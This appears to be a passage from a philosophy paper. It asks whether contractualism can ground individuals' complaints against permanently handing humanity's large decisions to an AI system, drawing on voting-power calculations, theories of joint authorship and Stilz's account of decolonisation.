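The finding on article 27 left out the complaint about who should decide what happened to the land. This is clearest in the remedy. Canada had offered the band benefits and programmes worth about 45 million Canadian dollars, along with a reserve of 95 square miles. According to Canada, the band had withdrawn from the negotiations. Ominayak said that the offer committed the government to "virtually nothing". The Committee nevertheless called Canada's proposed remedy appropriate. Canada maintained that its offer would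 let the band control its own way of life, so it might also have restored some self-government, but nothing in the finding required that. Terms that one side drew up and the other refused might repair the damage to a culture, but they are poorly suited to restoring a people's power to decide for itself.

One member of the Committee, Nisuke Ando, doubted there had been any violation. He thought the right to enjoy one's culture did not require preserving a traditional way of life intact at all costs, since technical development had always changed how people lived. This is a reasonable worry about a complaint based on culture, but it does not address the complaint Ominayak first made. Members of the band might have chosen to give up trapping and still objected to a provincial government making that choice for them.

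Holder describes a later case in which the difference seems to have mattered. Saami reindeer herders complained under article 27 that Finland had allowed logging on their winter pastures. They lost because the evidence did not persuade the Committee that the logging was a pressing threat to herding. Holder argues that if they could have appealed to self-determination, they could more easily have established a claim to a say in where the logging took place. Instead, they had to prove harm. People in the handover case would have no such harm to prove and could complain only of losing their say.

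These rulings don't show that individuals can have no complaint about the loss of self-determination. Holder points out that the restriction to individuals comes from particular treaties' procedures, and that some European procedures accept complaints from groups. The Committee did not object to several people complaining together if each claimed that her own rights had been breached. It could also decline to hear the claim under article 1 while affirming that peoples have the right. Contractualists can't do the same, because on their theory a claim that no individual can raise has no bearing on whether an act is wrong.

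### Four claims that conflict

The difficulty for contractualism can be put as a conflict among four claims, each of which is plausible on its own.

1. The handover wrongs people.
2. Only individuals' own complaints can make it wrong.
3. Each individual's own stake in collective control is slight.
4. Slight complaints cannot be added up.

The second claim follows from Scanlon's two restrictions. The third reflects how little influence one person among about eight billion has over the largest decisions. The fourth follows from the original form of pairwise comparison.

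The four claims conflict only if somebody has a larger complaint against forbidding the handover. If nobody gained anything from the handover, even a slight complaint would be enough reason to reject a principle permitting it. But suppose the system would stop an epidemic that human governments would fail to stop, and that a particular woman will die unless the handover goes ahead. She would lose her life under a principle forbidding it, while nobody else would lose more than a slight stake in collective control under a principle permitting it. Her complaint is stronger than any one of theirs, so nobody can reasonably reject the principle permitting the handover. The handover therefore wrongs no one, which contradicts premise 1.

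This example assumes that only a permanent handover could save her. A rival principle might let people use the system against the epidemic while keeping the power to switch it off. If that would save her too, she has no strong complaint against a ban on permanent handovers. Someone who defends the handover therefore has to explain why it must be irrevocable to bring its benefits, perhaps because people would otherwise switch the system off at the wrong moment. The four-premise argument is about cases where such an explanation is true.

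Some invented numbers show how much depends on premise 4. Let each person's stake in collective control count as 1 and an early death as 1,000. If we compare complaints one against one, the woman's is a thousand times stronger than anyone's complaint about losing control. If we add them, the eight billion slight complaints outweigh the deaths unless the handover would save more than eight million lives. But adding doesn't always favour the opponents of a handover. If the system would also make everyone a little better off, by an amount that counts as 2 for each person, the total benefit would be sixteen billion against a loss of eight billion. Adding complaints therefore supports the objection only if the benefits go to relatively few people or are smaller, person for person, than the loss of control.

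Kolodny's and Viehoff's views imply that premise 1 is false, at least where the handover leaves people equal. Everyone else has to give up one of the other three premises or show that the benefits do not outweigh even a slight complaint.

A contractualist who wants to keep Scanlon's original rule will probably deny premise 3. She might say that a share of control is worth more than its tiny effect on outcomes suggests, or that people lose their part in what Lovett and Zuehl call joint authorship, which could matter a great deal to someone who never had much influence. She cannot simply point to the value of running one's own life. In *Collective and Individual Self-Determination*, Gosepath (2022) argues that the step from individual autonomy to democracy depends too heavily on consensus, because people who disagree cannot each govern their shared world according to their own will. He prefers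 to base democracy on citizens' equal claim to political influence, but this doesn't obviously help in the handover case, where people's influence is equal because nobody has any.

Parfit gives up premise 4. He would let each person who stands to lose a small benefit appeal, on behalf of the whole group, to the group's total loss. Scanlon, in his revised view, also gives it up when the reasons of many people are relevant to the decision. On both views the complaints still belong to individuals, but they can have more weight together than separately.

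Anyone who thinks that humanity itself has a corporate claim, or that the end of self-government is bad without being bad for anyone in particular, will reject premise 2. People who believe in jointly held claims reject it too. They accept part of the reasoning behind it, that only individuals have moral standing, but deny that each individual must be able to bring the objection alone. If a joint claim gets its force from the number of people who share an interest, as the pedestrians' claim does, they also have to reject premise 4. Altman and Wellman also combine a concern for individuals with a right that no individual holds, but their argument is about legitimate states, and humanity is not a state.

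Denying premise 3 would require contractualists to concede the least, because they could keep their theory unchanged. They would have to show that one person among eight billion has a lot to lose.

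## The complaint about losing one's share of control

In the handover, a person most obviously loses her share of control over what humanity does. A share of control is one person's influence, however small, over a decision that many people make. If everyone has such a share, humanity's loss might consist only of about eight billion separate losses, and each person could complain of her own.

### What people can want from a decision

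Kolodny distinguishes three kinds of interest a person can have in a political decision. Her substantive interests concern the decision's effects, such as cleaner air or lower rents. Her interest in correspondence is in having the decision match what she chose or judged best, whether or not she had any part in it. Her interest in influence is in having her choice help determine the decision. Suppose a city builds a bridge that halves a commuter's journey. The bridge serves her substantive interests even if she voted against it. If she wanted the bridge but was too young to vote, she has correspondence without influence.

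A person's absolute influence is how much she has, regardless of how much others have, and her relative influence is how that amount compares with theirs. When a village grows from a hundred voters to a thousand, each voter's absolute influence falls, but the voters still have as much influence as one another.

People also use "influence" in stronger and weaker senses. Someone choosing her own lunch has control, since she gets what she picks whatever other people would prefer. A voter is decisive if changing her vote alone would have changed the result. She contributes if her vote helps bring about the result, even if the same side would have won without her.

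In the handover case everyone's welfare is secure, so nobody has a complaint based on substantive interests. Correspondence between a person's opinions and the decisions made doesn't explain the complaint either, because someone whose opinions happen to match the system's decisions may get her way more often than she did in a democracy. Her complaint has to be about influence, and it seems to depend on how much influence she had.

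### One vote among 8.2 billion

Suppose all 8.2 billion people, infants included, vote on whether to settle other planets, with a simple majority deciding. Each person's equal share of control is one vote in 8.2 billion.

A person's share of the votes is not the same as her influence. The political theorist Arash Abizadeh, in *How Much Power Does a Voter Have?*, describes a council where three parties hold 60, 30 and 10 per cent of the votes. The largest party wins every time, so the parties with 30 and 10 per cent both have no power.

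Felsenthal and Machover (2004), in *Voting Power Measurement*, blame some of the confusion on a tradition that treated voting power as an expected share of a fixed prize. Shares of a prize must add up to the whole prize, but members' influence over an outcome need not add up to a fixed total. In a committee of five, each member's equal share is a fifth whether the committee decides by majority or needs unanimity. Yet if the other four vote at random, a member is decisive in 6 of the 16 possible combinations of their votes under majority rule and in only 1 under unanimity.

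The usual measure of voting power is therefore the probability that a single vote is decisive, the definition used in *The Mathematics and Statistics of Voting Power* (Gelman, Katz and Tuerlinckx 2002). The geneticist Lionel Penrose proposed a version in 1946, while considering how to distribute votes in a world assembly. He assumed that everyone else votes as if tossing a fair coin. With N voters, the chance of being decisive is then roughly √(2/(πN)).

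For 8.2 billion voters, this comes to about 1 in 113,000. The chance is this high because random votes nearly cancel out. The number of yes votes would typically fall within about 45,000 of half, and a tie is the most likely single result in that narrow range. About once in 57,000 such votes, one side would win by a single vote and all 4.1 billion people on that side would be decisive, while in the other votes nobody would be.

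Even this much influence hardly helps anyone get her way. Penrose noted that a person's chance of being on the winning side is one half plus half her chance of being decisive. In the world vote, she would be on the winning side about 50.0004 per cent of the time.

But people do not vote like fair coins. Suppose each voter independently has a 51 per cent chance of voting yes and a 49 per cent chance of voting no. Yes would lead by 164 million votes on average, and random variation would typically change that lead by only about 90,000. The probability of a tie would be a decimal point followed by more than 700,000 zeros, so for practical purposes no one's vote would decide the result.

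That model underestimates the chance of casting a decisive vote, because it assumes an exact lean that nobody could know in advance. *Casting the decisive vote* mentions a theoretical estimate of one in a number 2,660 digits long for an American presidential election. A model built on polls and past results put the average voter's chance at about 1 in 60 million in 2008. According to *The Probability of Being Decisive and the Ethics of Voting* (2020), researchers now generally prefer estimates based on such data, though these have critics too.

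In *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work*, Gelman, Katz and Bafumi tested the random-voting model against American and European elections and rejected it. They found that the chance of casting a decisive vote is roughly inversely proportional to the number of voters, not to its square root. If the same held for the world vote, the chance would be something like one in several billion. This is a guess at the order of magnitude, since nobody has ever held such a vote.

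### A share of control against a life

Pairwise comparison weighs each person's share of control against the life of the woman who would die in an epidemic without the handover. In fairness, each person who would lose a share should count every vote they would have cast, since Scanlon allows adding within one life. Suppose the world held a hundred votes a year and a person took part for sixty years. Under the coin-tossing model, their chance of ever casting a decisive vote would be about 1 in 19. If the chance in each vote were instead 1 in 8.2 billion, their lifetime chance would be about 1 in 1.4 million.

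The coin-tossing figure is not negligible, and someone might reasonably mind losing that much influence. But even someone certain to settle one world vote in their lifetime would seem to have a weaker complaint than someone who would otherwise die young. If influence is valuable in proportion to the chance of being decisive, the person who would otherwise die young has a much stronger complaint than someone who loses only a chance of settling a vote.

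One reply is that a tiny chance of deciding something enormous can be worth a great deal. Defenders of voting often make this argument. The statistician Andrew Gelman, in *So what about that claim that probabilistic election forecasts depress voter turnout* (2020), discusses a standard formula under which a person should vote if P × B + D > C. P is the chance of being decisive, B the benefit of winning, D the satisfaction of doing one's duty and C the cost of voting. He argues that B can be very large in a national election if the voter cares about the benefit to society, because that benefit grows with the population. Barnett, in *Why You Should Vote to Change the Outcome*, also thinks that large social benefits can make voting rational even when P is tiny. A published reply, *The Case for Voting to Change the Outcomes Is Weaker*, objects that he accepts one key premise too quickly.

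Suppose Barnett and Gelman are right. Suppose also that the better result would give each of 8.2 billion people an extra year of life, and that a voter has a 1 in 8.2 billion chance of being decisive. The expected benefit of her vote is then one year of life, which easily justifies the trip to the polling station. But nearly all of that benefit goes to other people, and her own expected gain is about four thousandths of a second.

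Under the individualist restriction, she can't cite the rest of the year as part of her own complaint. She might answer that she cares about those other people, but their extra years would still be their own losses, and they can make their own complaints about them.

Even if contractualists let her count everyone's benefit, her complaint has a further problem. She now values her influence only because it might improve the outcome, and in the handover case the outcomes are good without it. If the system decides better than people would, raising the stakes strengthens the case for the handover. Estlund asks how robust the requirement of democracy is when some alternative "would perform profoundly better". His alternatives give extra votes to people who make better decisions, so they leave some people with less power than others, a drawback the handover doesn't have.

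A person might insist that she cares about the influence itself, and that influence over humanity's future is worth more than influence over parking. This seems right up to a point, since most people would rather have a hundredth of the say over whether to go to war than over a car park. But it is hard to tell how much of that preference would remain if both decisions were sure to turn out well. Even if some did, she would still need to explain why a billionth of the say over something momentous has more than trivial value.

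### Contributing without deciding

The calculation so far treats influence as the chance of being decisive. Abizadeh (2025), in *Elicitory Structural Power and Agential Power*, argues that this is a mistake about power in general. In one case, three assassins push a car over a cliff with their victim in the boot. Any two of them could have done it, but one alone could not. No single assassin made the difference, since the other two would have succeeded without him, but it would be absurd to conclude that nobody killed the victim.

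According to Abizadeh, an assassin helped cause the death if his push was needed in some set of pushes that was enough to move the car. Two pushes were enough, so the first assassin's push was needed in the pair he formed with either of the other two. He was therefore a partial cause of the death, though not a decisive one. Likewise, a voter on the winning side of a lopsided election helps cause the result.

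He has also devised a way to measure such contributions. In an electorate of five, a winning voter scores 1 if three people voted for the winner, 3/4 if four did and 3/5 if all five did. The score equals the chance that a voter's ballot would remain if winning votes were removed at random until only a bare majority was left. If 51 per cent of people voted yes in the world vote, each of them would get a surprisingly high score of about 0.98.

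On this measure a person's contribution is large. But more than four billion people would have the same score, and any one of them could have abstained without changing the result. The score is high because nearly all the winning votes were needed, which is a fact about the votes taken together and not an achievement of any one voter. Nor is being a cause of something obviously valuable in itself. An assassin who learned that the others could have succeeded without him would be no less guilty, but he might well doubt that his taking part had served any purpose.

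Beisbart (2008), in *Groups Can Make a Difference*, measures how far a voter can join groups that make a difference to whether a bill passes, which is closer to what she might care about. This is a real ability, and the handover would take it away. Whether it matters much to her probably depends on what she thinks of acting with the group. If she values taking part for its own sake, her complaint is different in kind from one about the size of her influence.

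### Power in a majority

Abizadeh gives another reason to think that the usual measures understate voters' power. A member of a lasting majority usually finds that many others are ready to vote as she does. Abizadeh calls this the power of numbers, and she has it even if she cannot tell any of them what to do. He thinks it explains why members of a permanent minority can have less power than other citizens even though their votes count equally.

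Ingham and Kolodny (2023), in *Is One More Powerful with Numbers on One's Side?*, test this idea on a society that regularly votes on white supremacy. All 2,000,001 white voters support it and all 1,000,000 black voters oppose it. Ingham and Kolodny agree that the black voters have a serious objection, but deny that each has less voting power than each white voter. If one white voter had voted no, he would have lost, because the rest would still have voted yes. No voter of either race could have changed the result alone.

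The answer changes only if we assume that whatever changed his vote would also have changed the other white voters' votes. Philosophers call this backtracking because it alters the events that led up to the choice as well as the choice itself. Ingham and Kolodny give the example of a man who prays for rain on exactly those mornings when the forecast predicts it. Backtracking would imply that he can make it rain by praying, since if he had prayed on a dry day, rain would have been forecast and would therefore probably have fallen.

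In their other example, a boss threatens to sack any worker who votes for a union, and nobody does. One could argue that if any one worker had voted for the union, that would have been because the boss never made the threat, and then everyone else would have voted for it too. On this reasoning, each worker had the power, together with her colleagues, to bring in the union. Ingham and Kolodny call this "a cruel joke in the mouth of the boss", which seems right.

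Once they rule out backtracking, Abizadeh's own scores can be higher for a voter in the minority than for one in the majority. In their five-voter example, one voter usually loses four to one, but two of the others sometimes join her to form a bare majority of three. If this happens in more than 3 votes out of 23, she has more expected power than a voter who always opposes her, despite losing most of the time.

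Abizadeh's 2025 article keeps the idea that people can have power through preferences they share with others. He describes a small business owner who, for family reasons, would never move away. The government keeps taxes low because it fears that other owners would leave. If the economy changed and those owners came to prefer higher taxes to pay for schools, he would probably prefer higher taxes too, and he would get them. Abizadeh counts this as power because what the man gets varies with what he wants. But if he alone changed his mind, taxes would stay the same, so Ingham and Kolodny's objection seems to apply here too.

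Even if people have power through belonging to a majority, this gives little support to the complaint against the handover. Members of lasting majorities would lose a good deal of that power, but members of lasting minorities would have very little to lose, since their side never wins.

Abizadeh's wider theory also poses a problem for opponents of the handover who rely on it. He thinks people can have power without doing anything. For example, a mafia godfather's henchmen may guess what he wants and do it before he says a word. The godfather has power because things would go differently if he wanted something else. A system that detected what people wanted and adjusted its decisions to suit them might therefore leave them with considerable power, perhaps more than their votes ever gave them.

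A system that simply provided good lives would leave people with no share of control. Abizadeh compares it to a water supply that needs no maintenance and would keep delivering water even if someone came to prefer kombucha. But anyone who would still feel a loss under a system that always responded to her wishes must care about affecting decisions through her own actions, not just about whether decisions vary with what she wants.

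### The right to a say

A person could complain about losing her right to influence without claiming that the influence was large. Rights often matter more than the use people make of them. If an official struck a citizen off the electoral roll, telling her that she had lost only a 1 in 60 million chance of casting the deciding vote would not answer her complaint.

Part of her grievance is that she lost her vote while everyone else kept theirs, and the handover singles nobody out in this way. Other rights matter even without such a comparison. A patient has reason to value her right to refuse an operation even if she never wants to refuse one. But that right gives her control, because the surgeon must respect her refusal whatever anyone else prefers. The right to vote gives nobody control over the result, so its importance needs some other explanation.

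A person's right to vote may matter to her because, by giving it to her, other people recognise her as fit to help run their common affairs. If they hand over all large decisions on the grounds that humans decide badly, they withdraw that recognition. The loss affects her status as an individual, so Scanlon's theory can count her complaint.

The complaint about being judged unfit for self-government is stronger than one about losing a small chance of affecting the outcome, but its strength is uncertain. Supporters of the handover pass the same judgement on themselves, which makes it more like modesty than contempt. The judgement may also be true if the system does decide better. But a person can resent being told that she is unfit to run her own life even if she would run it badly, and perhaps people can also resent being told that they are unfit to govern themselves together.

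The history of struggles for the vote suggests that many people value having a say a great deal, and some have risked death for it. But they usually wanted it for a whole class of people, along with fairer laws and an end to their inferior standing. It would be odd for someone to give her life so that she alone could gain one vote among 8.2 billion. If the right to vote is worth dying for, it is probably not because of what it gives a single voter.

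### Having less say than others

The relative version of the complaint doesn't depend on anyone having much influence. Suppose every man in the world had two votes and every woman had one. Each woman could object, even if a second vote would have only one chance in several billion of changing the result.

In *The Pecking Order*, Kolodny (2023) traces such objections to claims against inferiority. He thinks people have a claim that nobody should stand above or below anybody else, and that this claim explains much of what matters in democracy, the rule of law and objections to paternalism.

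Avoiding inferiority doesn't require that everyone be equally likely to affect a result. As Ingham and Kolodny point out, swing voters have more actual voting power than loyal party supporters, and nobody calls that undemocratic. If equality required equal voting power in this sense, a citizen who began to think for himself might make power less equal, and so have a reason not to think for himself. Having an equal vote under the rules seems closer to what matters.

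Elected representatives are a harder case because they have far more influence than the people who elect them. Bistagnino (2025), in *Rescuing Democratic Representation From Equal Influence*, reports Kolodny's view that representation need not make citizens inferior if they keep enough control over decisions. She doubts that this accurately describes how representatives and citizens interact. In the handover case, citizens would keep no control, but they would also have no representatives above them.

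Some philosophers question the link between influence and standing. *Democracy and Social Equality* argues that unequal power is at most contingently connected with social inequality. Sharp (2024), in *What's Wrong with Social Hierarchy?*, asks whether Kolodny has explained why hierarchies are objectionable in themselves. If these criticisms are sound, having less influence than others gives a person a complaint only when it leads to something else, such as contempt or servility.

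Even if Kolodny is right, the relative complaint disappears in the handover case. Everyone ends up equally powerless, so no one can complain of having less power than other people.

In the actual world, influence is very unequal, which weakens the complaint further. A dictator's subject has much less influence than the dictator, and the handover would make their influence equal. If relative influence were all that mattered, the subject would have reason to welcome the handover. The dictator would lose his superior influence, but he had no claim to it.

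The complaint returns if some people, most likely the system's owners, keep control of the system. If they could still redirect it, everyone else would be subject to them, and each of those people would have a powerful objection. This differs from the handover case, in which no one keeps control, but it may be a more realistic danger.

Owners who had given up the controls might still have power over other people in a less obvious way. Abizadeh describes an old mafia boss who can no longer leave his bed or punish anybody. His henchmen still carry out his wishes because they cannot imagine doing anything else. If the owners had trained the system to anticipate their wishes, it might serve them in the same way after they could no longer command it. Other people could then object that the owners had power over them, even though the owners never gave an order.

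The case is less clear if the makers set the system's aims once and it ignored the makers from then on. They would have had far more influence over the future than anyone else, but they would now have no more power over it than their neighbours. Kolodny tolerates entrenched constitutions, which suggests that he would not find this objectionable in itself. Someone who had to live alongside the people who had settled her future might disagree.

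The remaining candidate for a superior is the system itself. If it is an algorithm with no will, people are no more inferior to it than farmers are to the weather. It would be much more like a master if it had its own purposes, could change its mind about how to treat people, and was accountable to nobody. It might also have to count as an individual with whom people could have a social relation, and it is uncertain what that would require.

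If it did count, each person would have a serious complaint, because she would be wholly subject to a superior for the rest of her life. That complaint might be strong enough to weigh against some of the benefits of the handover, though perhaps not against a life. But it would be a complaint about having a master rather than about losing a share of control. The last person on Earth, alone with the machine, could make the same complaint even though she would have nobody to govern with.

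## The complaint about losing a part in joint self-government

A part in joint self-government is like a part in a duet, which each singer enjoys herself but can't have alone. If self-government is a good of this kind, losing it could give each person a complaint of her own that doesn't depend on her chance of casting a deciding vote. The last person on Earth could not make this complaint, because she would have no one to govern with, though she could still complain of having a master.

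### From running one's own life to governing together

Lovett and Zuehl start from Joseph Raz's account of personal autonomy, on which an autonomous person is part author of her own life. People want good partners, careers and homes, but they also want to have chosen them. Someone who got her partner by lottery has missed something even if the match is happy. Liking the result doesn't make her its author, since authorship requires her life to go as it does partly because of what she intended.

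Laws and public institutions shape many parts of life that private choices cannot. The idea that a citizen can be the author of her country's laws, as she is of her career, faces two objections. The first is that a voter whose ballot changed nothing did not cause the result. Lovett and Zuehl reply, much as Abizadeh does to the puzzle about the assassins, that every vote for the winner is a partial cause of the victory, even if the winner would have won without it.

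The more difficult objection is that being the author of a career or a marriage seems to require control over it, and citizens cannot all control the same law. Lovett and Zuehl accept this and conclude that no citizen is the sole author of anything important in politics. But they think people can also be authors through shared intentions.

Suppose two housemates decide together to paint their house blue. Drawing on the philosopher Michael Bratman, Lovett and Zuehl say that people have a joint intention when they meet three conditions. First, each person aims for the group to act together. Second, each has a plan for contributing, and the plans are compatible. For example, one housemate plans to paint the front and back, and the other plans to paint the sides. Third, most of them are disposed to do their part only if they think enough others will do theirs. Neither housemate needs to want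 to paint the house alone.

If this intention leads to a blue house in the normal way, the housemates are its joint authors. Neither controlled the colour, since the other could have refused. So a person can be an author of something without controlling it. The objection about control therefore fails, provided joint authorship is worth something to each author.

Lovett and Zuehl rely mostly on examples to show that taking part in joint self-government is good for a person. When the drummer in a jazz quartet changes tempo, the clarinettist follows, and if the song turns out beautifully, it is good for each player to have helped make it so. A married couple may start with conventional ideas about marriage, but much of its value comes from making the relationship their own. Thousands of partners in a large firm can work out a strategy together and each carry out a part of it. The quartet and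 the marriage are persuasive, though affection and the pleasure of company may explain some of their appeal. The firm is closer to politics but less moving, since a partner might be proud of what the firm achieved or might mainly want her share of the profits.

Their political example is the American Social Security programme. Suppose that in 1932 many Democratic voters aimed to create it together, planned to vote for Franklin Roosevelt, and were disposed to vote for him if they expected enough others to do the same. If their intention led to his election, to large Democratic majorities in Congress in 1934 and to the programme's creation a year later, these voters were the programme's joint authors. Although no single voter decided the outcome, each lived in a society that she and others had deliberately changed.

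Lovett and Zuehl's account suits contractualism because the benefit belongs to each voter. The account relies on the intentions of individual citizens, not on a separate entity, the People, with a will of its own. A citizen can have these intentions only if other citizens have certain attitudes too, but the intentions are still hers. So she can object on her own behalf to losing joint authorship, as the individualist restriction requires.

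In *Individualism, Systematic Domination, and Democratic Representation*, a reply to critics, Kolodny (2025) agrees that love and friendship are among the greatest goods in life and are impossible without other people, but he doubts that being part of a self-governing society is one of these goods. He also insists that if a social structure is objectionable, some individual must have an objection to it "on their own behalf".

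If it is, people could have a complaint even against a system that gave them whatever they jointly wanted. Lovett and Zuehl say that if a third party constantly arranges the world so that people's joint intentions come true, the people may not count as having expressed those intentions. They also say that privates in the US army presumably shared their generals' aim of liberating France but were not governing themselves, because, like the pyramid builders, they could not have organised an alternative. People whose guardian happened to share all their goals would be in much the same position as the privates.

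### Makers and takers

The history of colonialism is evidence that people care about this good outside philosophers' examples. Stilz (2015), in *Decolonization and Self-Determination*, asks why colonial powers were wrong to keep their colonies. On one theory, which she calls instrumentalist, they were wrong because they governed unjustly. In the Congo under King Leopold of Belgium, for example, officials held families hostage until the men brought in enough rubber, and up to half the population died. But on this theory, people would have no objection to a reformed colonial government that protected their basic rights. Stilz thinks the theory treats people only as "takers", who benefit from institutions, and overlooks their interest in being "makers" of those institutions.

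On the democratic theory, the complaint of the colonies' inhabitants is that they lacked a vote. Stilz tests this by imagining that France overthrew Muammar Qaddafi's government in 2011, annexed Libya, governed it justly and gave Libyans the same political rights as everyone else in France. She thinks the Libyans would still have an objection, even if a French majority had carried a referendum on the annexation held across both countries. Their complaint would not be about their share of control, because, she notes, voting alongside 72 million people instead of 6 million would not greatly reduce the average Libyan's chance of changing a decision, which is tiny in any large democracy.

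The Irish elected members of the British parliament from 1801 until independence, and France gave adult Algerians full citizenship in the 1950s. The democratic theory has trouble explaining why either people still had a claim to a state of its own.

On Stilz's own associative theory, citizens jointly maintain their state by obeying its laws, paying taxes and cooperating with its officials, often as their part in a shared effort. If the state protects basic rights and most citizens willingly affirm their cooperation, they can see it as their own creation, and it has a value for them that an equally just replacement would lack. A tourist in Brazil needs some legal system to be in force, but if Argentina annexed the country overnight, Argentine law would serve her just as well. A Brazilian who valued what she and her compatriots had built would care about the change.

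The handover would put institutions that people had not made in place of those they had, so Stilz's theory seems to support a complaint against it. But the complaint might not last. She thinks people can affirm their institutions without full democracy, as long as they are free to form and express dissenting opinions. She also thinks a people can come to affirm institutions that outsiders first imposed by force. American plantation owners overthrew the Hawaiian monarchy in 1893, and the United States annexed the islands five years later. In a later referendum, 93 per cent voted for statehood. Stilz concludes that such widespread support, together with reasonably just government, supersedes any reason to restore independence.

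People living under the system might likewise obey its laws willingly, serve in its courts and come to value the society they maintained together. By Stilz's standard, they could then be makers of their institutions again, and only those who remembered the old institutions or never accepted the new ones would have much of a complaint. Explaining what their contented grandchildren had lost would take Lovett and Zuehl's stricter requirement that people's joint intentions actually determine what their institutions do.

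### Whether billions can share an intention

That requirement is harder to meet in larger groups. Two centuries ago Benjamin Constant thought that each person's influence in a modern state was "lost in the multitude". Lovett and Zuehl reply that this worry assumes a person's authorship of a policy is proportional to her individual influence over it. They call this the individual proportionality premise and reject it. In their view, her authorship depends on how much influence her joint intention has, and that intention may be very influential because millions of people share it. She does need some individual influence, but only in the way that each atom in a thrown brick helps to break a window.

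If Lovett and Zuehl are right, a person's stake in collective control need not be slight just because she is one of eight billion, which a contractualist needs to be true to keep Scanlon's original rule. But their view has a strange consequence. Suppose two women have the same intention and vote the same way on settling other planets, but the post office loses one of their ballots. If voting was all either of them did, the woman whose ballot was counted is an author of the result and the other is not, although their influence differs by one vote in 8.2 billion.

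When a good depends on taking part, a small difference in what someone contributes often determines whether she has that good at all. If a player in a huge marching band misses the parade because her bus breaks down, the audience won't hear the difference, but she misses the whole experience of playing.

Another challenge is that if sharing authorship with millions doesn't dilute it, it is hard to see why it would be bad for all citizens to vote on whom a woman marries. Lovett and Zuehl answer that she would often lose the vote, and that even when she won, her authorship would be fragile, because she would have lost if she had wanted to marry someone else. People usually want secure authorship of their lives, and they have it when a decision is theirs alone. This answer seems right, but it makes joint authorship less secure than running one's own life, and probably less valuable.

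It is also unclear whether humanity has any joint intentions. Philosophers often add a fourth condition, that the members of a group all know about each other's intentions. Lovett and Zuehl consider this too demanding for large groups and favour something weaker, without saying exactly what. Even without the fourth condition, every author must share the aim and have some plan for contributing.

The eradication of smallpox, which the World Health Organization declared complete in 1980, is about as good a candidate for joint action by humanity as history offers. The United States and the Soviet Union both supported the campaign, and health workers in many countries had compatible plans. But a mother who took her child to be vaccinated was probably trying to protect the child, not to rid the world of a disease. By Lovett and Zuehl's conditions, only a small part of humanity jointly authored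 the campaign.

Shapiro (2011), in *Massively Shared Agency*, argues that theories like Bratman's are too strict for large undertakings because many of the people involved don't care whether they succeed. In his example, Abel offers Baker and Charlie $1,000 each to follow his instructions. He tells Baker to scrape the old paint off his house and Charlie to apply the new paint. When Charlie threatens to quit halfway through, Baker doesn't care, since he will be paid either way. Baker evidently never intended that the two of them paint the house. Yet if Charlie stays and they finish the job, they will have intentionally painted it together. Shapiro thinks most large organisations depend on people like Baker.

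On this looser account, humanity would count as acting together more often, but that would hardly help the complaint against the handover. If Abel bought a painting machine and paid Baker anyway, Baker would lose nothing he cared about. Joint authorship seemed valuable because the result expressed what each person wanted the group to do, and Baker lacks this. Opponents of the handover therefore do better to keep the strict conditions and admit that few people are currently authors of anything humanity does as a whole. Far more people are authors of what their own countries do, and the handover would end that too, for large decisions.

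### People who disagree

Even within one country, citizens rarely all want the same thing. On Lovett and Zuehl's account, a policy expresses the joint intentions of the people who wanted it, so those who lose a vote enjoy less self-government than those who win. Lovett and Zuehl accept this, and add that deep disagreement reduces how much self-government a society can achieve. They see an advantage in small communities because any disagreement within a small community also exists in the larger one that contains it. By this reasoning, humanity is worse placed to govern itself than any group within it.

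They offer two reasons why losers still have some share in self-government. Parties take turns in power, and each usually makes only small changes to existing policy, so people who lost the last election still live under many laws their own side shaped. People can also agree on the general character of a policy while arguing about its details. Britons who disagree about whether the National Health Service should get £190 billion or £200 billion may still share the intention that the state provide healthcare.

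Humanity might share a few general aims of this kind, such as avoiding nuclear war. If that aim helped prevent a war, the people who shared it and acted on it could be joint authors of the peace. On more contested questions, such as whether to settle other planets, only the winning side would be authors of the decision. Someone who expected to lose most of these votes would have less reason to mind the handover.

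That conclusion may underestimate what outvoted citizens get from deciding things together. Stilz often disagrees with her colleagues about whom to hire, but she would feel disrespected if the dean overruled their decision, even if he appointed the candidate she had preferred. She would rather be outvoted by them than get her way through an outsider. If citizens feel the same about each other, losing a vote does not deprive them of everything that matters in self-government. Stilz admits, however, that some groups are so persistently alienated that their relationship with other citizens has no value for them. Such a group would lose little in the handover except the hope of something better.

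### People who take no part, or who take part badly

Many people don't want to govern anything. Lovett and Zuehl hold that citizens who take no part in politics miss out on joint authorship, which suggests that the handover would take nothing from them. Stilz thinks that inactive people can still value what they belong to. She doesn't attend college-wide faculty meetings and can't name all the deans, but she would be upset if her university merged with another, even if her job stayed the same. Other people are more like Albert Einstein, who reportedly compared his allegiance to a government to his dealings with a life insurance company. Stilz concedes that if most people felt as he did, the objections to an empire that governed justly would be much weaker.

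Contractualists can say that someone like Einstein still has a complaint. Complaints rest on generic reasons, so he can have a reason to want politics open to him even if he doesn't care about it. He now stays out by choice and could change his mind, but after the handover he couldn't take part even if he wanted to.

A person's choice to stay out of politics also affects how much she has lost. Lovett (2020), in *Democratic Autonomy and the Shortcomings of Citizens*, imagines a graduate who studies two careers and then takes a pill that makes her forget everything she learned. Her choice of career is then less autonomous than it would have been, but because she chose to take the pill, this detracts less from the autonomy of her life as a whole. Similarly, someone who ignores politics by choice may have little joint authorship without having a much less autonomous life, but the lack of joint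 authorship detracts more from her autonomy if she has no alternative.

Lovett is mainly concerned with citizens who take part but know little, reason badly or adopt their opinions from politicians. He argues that people choose autonomously only to the extent that they know the relevant consequences of their choices and are free of certain kinds of influence. Voters often fall short on both counts. Larry Bartels estimated how Americans would have voted in the presidential elections from 1972 to 1992 if they had been fully informed. On average, a voter's probability of choosing a given candidate differed by about ten percentage points from what it would have been with full information. If people had voted at random, the difference would have been only twenty points. In another study, David Broockman and Daniel Butler persuaded state legislators to write to constituents who disagreed with them.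 Letters that just stated the legislator's position changed people's opinions, and letters with more arguments were no more persuasive.

Lovett infers that where citizens' shortcomings already deprive them of joint authorship, the value of joint authorship gives them less reason to refuse power to experts. The same goes for refusing power to a machine. He adds that equality may still count against rule by experts. Opponents of the handover cannot make that objection, because the handover doesn't threaten equality.

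Lovett and Zuehl can appeal instead to the opportunity for self-government. A manipulated voter has a complaint against the people who manipulate her. The handover would not give her an independent judgement about politics, and it would ensure that she could never use one. Lovett and Zuehl think people may be owed the conditions for self-government whether or not they will use them well, which would give her a complaint about losing those conditions.

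But if an opportunity matters only for what it might lead to, its value to a person depends on how likely she is to use it. Humanity might learn to govern itself well within a few centuries, and the handover would destroy that prospect. Someone alive today will probably miss most of those centuries, and under the individualist restriction she cannot add their value to her own complaint. She can cite only the chance that humanity will learn to govern itself well in her lifetime and that she will have a part in it. The complaint is much stronger for a citizen of a working democracy, who already has a part in self-government to lose, than for someone who could only hope for one.

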